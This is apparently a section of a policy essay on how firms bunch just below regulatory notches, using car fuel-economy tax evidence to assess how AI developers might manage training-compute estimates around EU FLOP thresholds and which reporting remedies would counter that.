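Firms that can control a measured quantity often stop just on the favourable side of a notch, which is called *bunching*. Sallee and Slemrod looked for it in the American Gas Guzzler Tax on cars with low fuel economy. A car rated at 14.5 miles per gallon owed $4,500, while one rated at 14.4 owed $5,400. The tax changed at every rating ending in .5, so without manipulation about as many cars should have been rated just below these points as at them.

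Among 1,221 taxed models from 1991 to 2009, 150 had ratings ending in .5 and only 99 had ratings ending in .4. If both endings were equally likely, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 0.0007. The pattern was absent among cars too efficient to be taxed and among light trucks, which were exempt. Models that sold in larger numbers were more likely to be on the favourable side, as expected if each adjustment had a fixed cost.

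Carmakers could do this without misreporting anything, by fitting lighter parts, using low-friction lubricants or adding a spoiler late in development. AI developers have an even simpler method, which is to end training early. If a 100-day run is on course for 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, stopping three days early brings it just below the 10^25 threshold. A cluster of models just below the threshold would show that developers were responding to the law, but not that their estimates were wrong.

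Bunching can also be evidence of false reporting. *Buenas Notches*, a survey of research on notches, cites a study of the very narrow brackets in American income tax tables. Taxpayers bunched within these brackets, which the study interpreted as a symptom of evasion. An auditor who finds compute figures clustered just below a threshold should check whether the developers shortened their training runs or changed their assumptions.

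Rounding can also create a notch. A car's highway rating of 29.49 appears as 29 on the American label, while 29.50 appears as 30. Sallee and Slemrod found that carmakers also adjusted cars to get past these rounding points. If the Commission let providers round to two significant figures before comparing an estimate with the threshold, developers would have a reason to aim just below 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP.

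Firms may also change another feature of a product if the rules depend on it. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, studied Japanese fuel-economy standards, which loosened in steps as cars got heavier. They compared the number of cars at each weight with the smooth distribution they would expect without the rules. About 10% of cars had gained an average of 110 kg in response. They put the cost of this added weight at around $1 billion a year, because heavier cars are more dangerous to other people in a crash.

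Definitions can have similar effects. When Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, manufacturers began to sell panel trucks with windows and upholstered back seats. Erben and colleagues expect every definition of training compute to create an incentive to design models that technically comply but defeat the purpose of the count. For instance, a developer could publish its synthetic data so that the compute used to generate it no longer counts.

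Not every threshold leads to bunching. Ito and Sallee cite evidence that American livestock farms shrank to avoid stricter federal rules, but they also cite a study that found no sign of firms changing their size to qualify for an exemption from the Clean Air Act.

### Are AI models bunching below the thresholds?

There are too few models to tell whether they bunch below the 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP thresholds, and no published study appears to have tested for this in data from 2025 or 2026. If the April 2025 counts followed a smooth pattern, there were about four models between 0.9 and 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP and three between 1.0 and 1.1 × 10^25. With seven models, chance would be an unlikely explanation only if all seven were below the threshold. A researcher would need about 150 models near the threshold to have a good chance of detecting bunching as strong as in the Gas Guzzler data.

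There is even less evidence around the 10^26 threshold, since only two public models were above it in April 2025. Most of these models also predate the laws' main duties, and model databases lag several months behind releases.

Public estimates of training compute are too imprecise to show whether developers aim just below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If ten developers each used exactly 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP, estimates that could be wrong by a factor of three could fall anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.9 × 10^25. MIRI puts DeepSeek-R1 at roughly 0.4 × 10^25 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at roughly 0.5 × 10^25. Both are well below the threshold and give no sign that their developers were aiming for it. Regulators could test this better with the figures in providers' technical documentation, once there are enough models.

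### The case that the margin hardly matters

Training compute for the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, it increases by 30% in about two months. A company that used its whole margin to exempt one model would probably exceed the threshold with its next one, so the margin would delay its duties only briefly.

Compute is also a rough proxy for risk. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a 30% measurement error is equivalent to about three months of progress in methods. Experts disagree by much more than 30% about where the threshold should be. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that the Commission can concentrate on the most advanced models, while MIRI's proposed treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. These thresholds differ by a factor of 100, though they have different purposes.

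This is a good reason not to spend large sums measuring every model to within a few per cent, but a less convincing reason to ignore how developers use the margin. A rough threshold can still apply equally to everyone, but if only some developers exploit the margin, they gain an advantage over their competitors.

The two-month figure also depends on the growth rate of training compute at the frontier, and smaller developers may grow much more slowly. If a company doubles its training compute each year, a 30% margin delays crossing the threshold by four and a half months. If it increases compute by 20% a year, the margin could keep it below the threshold for about 17 months. The largest companies pass 10^25 FLOP once and then far exceed it, so the developers that stay near the threshold are likely to be the smaller ones, for whom the duties are a heavier burden.

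Growth in frontier models' training compute doesn't directly affect the one-third test for modified models, which compares the modification's compute only with the original model's. A modifier can also use the margin twice, by underreporting its own compute and overreporting the original model's. Suppose it uses 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model that originally took 3 × 10^24, a ratio of 50%. It could report 1.16 × 10^24 for its own work and 4.28 × 10^24 for the original. Both true figures would be within 30% of the reported ones, but the reported ratio would be 27%, which is below the one-third threshold.

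If the threshold stays fixed, the Commission will also have more models near it to deal with. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Its median for 10^26 FLOP is 81. If the count declines smoothly between those two thresholds, about 13 models will be between 1.0 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with eight in April 2025. Their share of all models above 10^25 FLOP will fall from 27% to 8%.

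The forecast also includes a threshold set at one tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. In the median forecasts, this threshold would cover a stable 14 to 16 new models a year. But every developer's duties would then depend on an estimate of one company's compute, and if that estimate were 30% too high, the threshold would be 30% too high as well.

### Comparing the remedies

A regulator can reduce these incentives by making exploitation less useful or accurate measurement more valuable. The main options reward different behaviour:

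| Remedy | What it rewards | How a developer could still exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Method fixed before training | Choosing a sound method early | Choosing the method it expects to give a lower figure |
| Both estimates reported and combined by a set formula | Disclosing all the evidence | Using low assumptions in both |
| Higher decision point for documented accuracy | Better records | Understating its uncertainty |
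| Conservative defaults for missing data | Complete records | Keeping poor records when far below the threshold |
| Checks for one-sided error | Unbiased estimates over several models | Training too few models for a reliable test |
| Duties that rise in steps | Less effort spent on avoiding any one threshold | Aiming just below each step |

Reporting both estimates is the most direct remedy for providers choosing the lower one. If the provider had to use the geometric mean, the average error in the earlier example would fall from 8.5% to less than 1%. Even the harmonic mean that Erben and colleagues propose would be only about 1% too low. The EU adopted a similar remedy for cars after the dispute over inflated emissions. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2042* (2018) required manufacturers to report measured values so that the Commission could compare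 them with the declared ones.

Fixing the method in advance works less well alone, because a developer may already know which method usually gives it a lower figure. It is still useful alongside reporting both estimates, because a developer that hasn't fixed its method could calculate several versions of each estimate and report the lowest pair. A developer should be able to change the method if its training plan changes, provided it explains why and also reports the result under the old method.

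A margin that shrinks as accuracy improves can backfire, because it gives careful developers less leeway than careless ones and a reason to hide their good records. Developers need to benefit from accuracy, as they would under a guard band at 95% confidence. Cutting the expanded uncertainty from 30% to 10% would then raise the decision point from 0.80 to 0.92 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer could use about 15% more training compute without notifying, which might justify the cost of better records. An auditor would have to check the claimed uncertainty, because developers would also gain by understating it.

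Conservative defaults, such as the substitute data that power stations must use when measurements are missing, encourage developers to keep complete records. They would be most useful for missing utilisation figures, where the uncertainty is largest. But a default that is far too high leads to the same unnecessary notifications as a wide guard band.

Checks for one-sided error are good at finding a developer that consistently understates its figures, but they would often miss one that reports the lower of two estimates. The lower estimate is too low only 75% of the time, so if a developer filed eight reports this way, there would be only about a 10% chance that all eight were too low. A regulator would therefore still need to ask for both estimates.

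Casper and colleagues suggest a separate threshold for development cost as a further safeguard. A developer could reduce its compute by replacing synthetic data, which takes a lot of compute to generate, with data written by people, which takes none but is expensive. The reverse switch would save money but use more compute, so staying below both thresholds would be harder than staying below one. Cost estimates would need their own accounting rules, which makes this a longer-term option.

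Duties that rise in steps would reduce what a developer gains by staying below any one threshold. MIRI's proposed treaty has two steps, with monitoring from 10^22 FLOP and a ban above 10^24. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends matching thresholds to the purpose of the regulation, which would allow a low threshold for notification and a higher one for expensive security measures. But the Gas Guzzler Tax had many steps, and carmakers still designed cars to fall just on the lower-tax side of them. Sallee and Slemrod found only mixed evidence that carmakers responded more strongly to larger steps. More thresholds would mean more borderline estimates to check, and the EU would need to change the law to add them.

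The Commission could revise its guidelines to require both estimates and a method fixed in advance. These are the best remedies to try first because they would add little work for developers that already keep good records. Rewards for accuracy and checks for one-sided error depend on audits, so the Commission should add them as it gains the staff and reference data that audits require.
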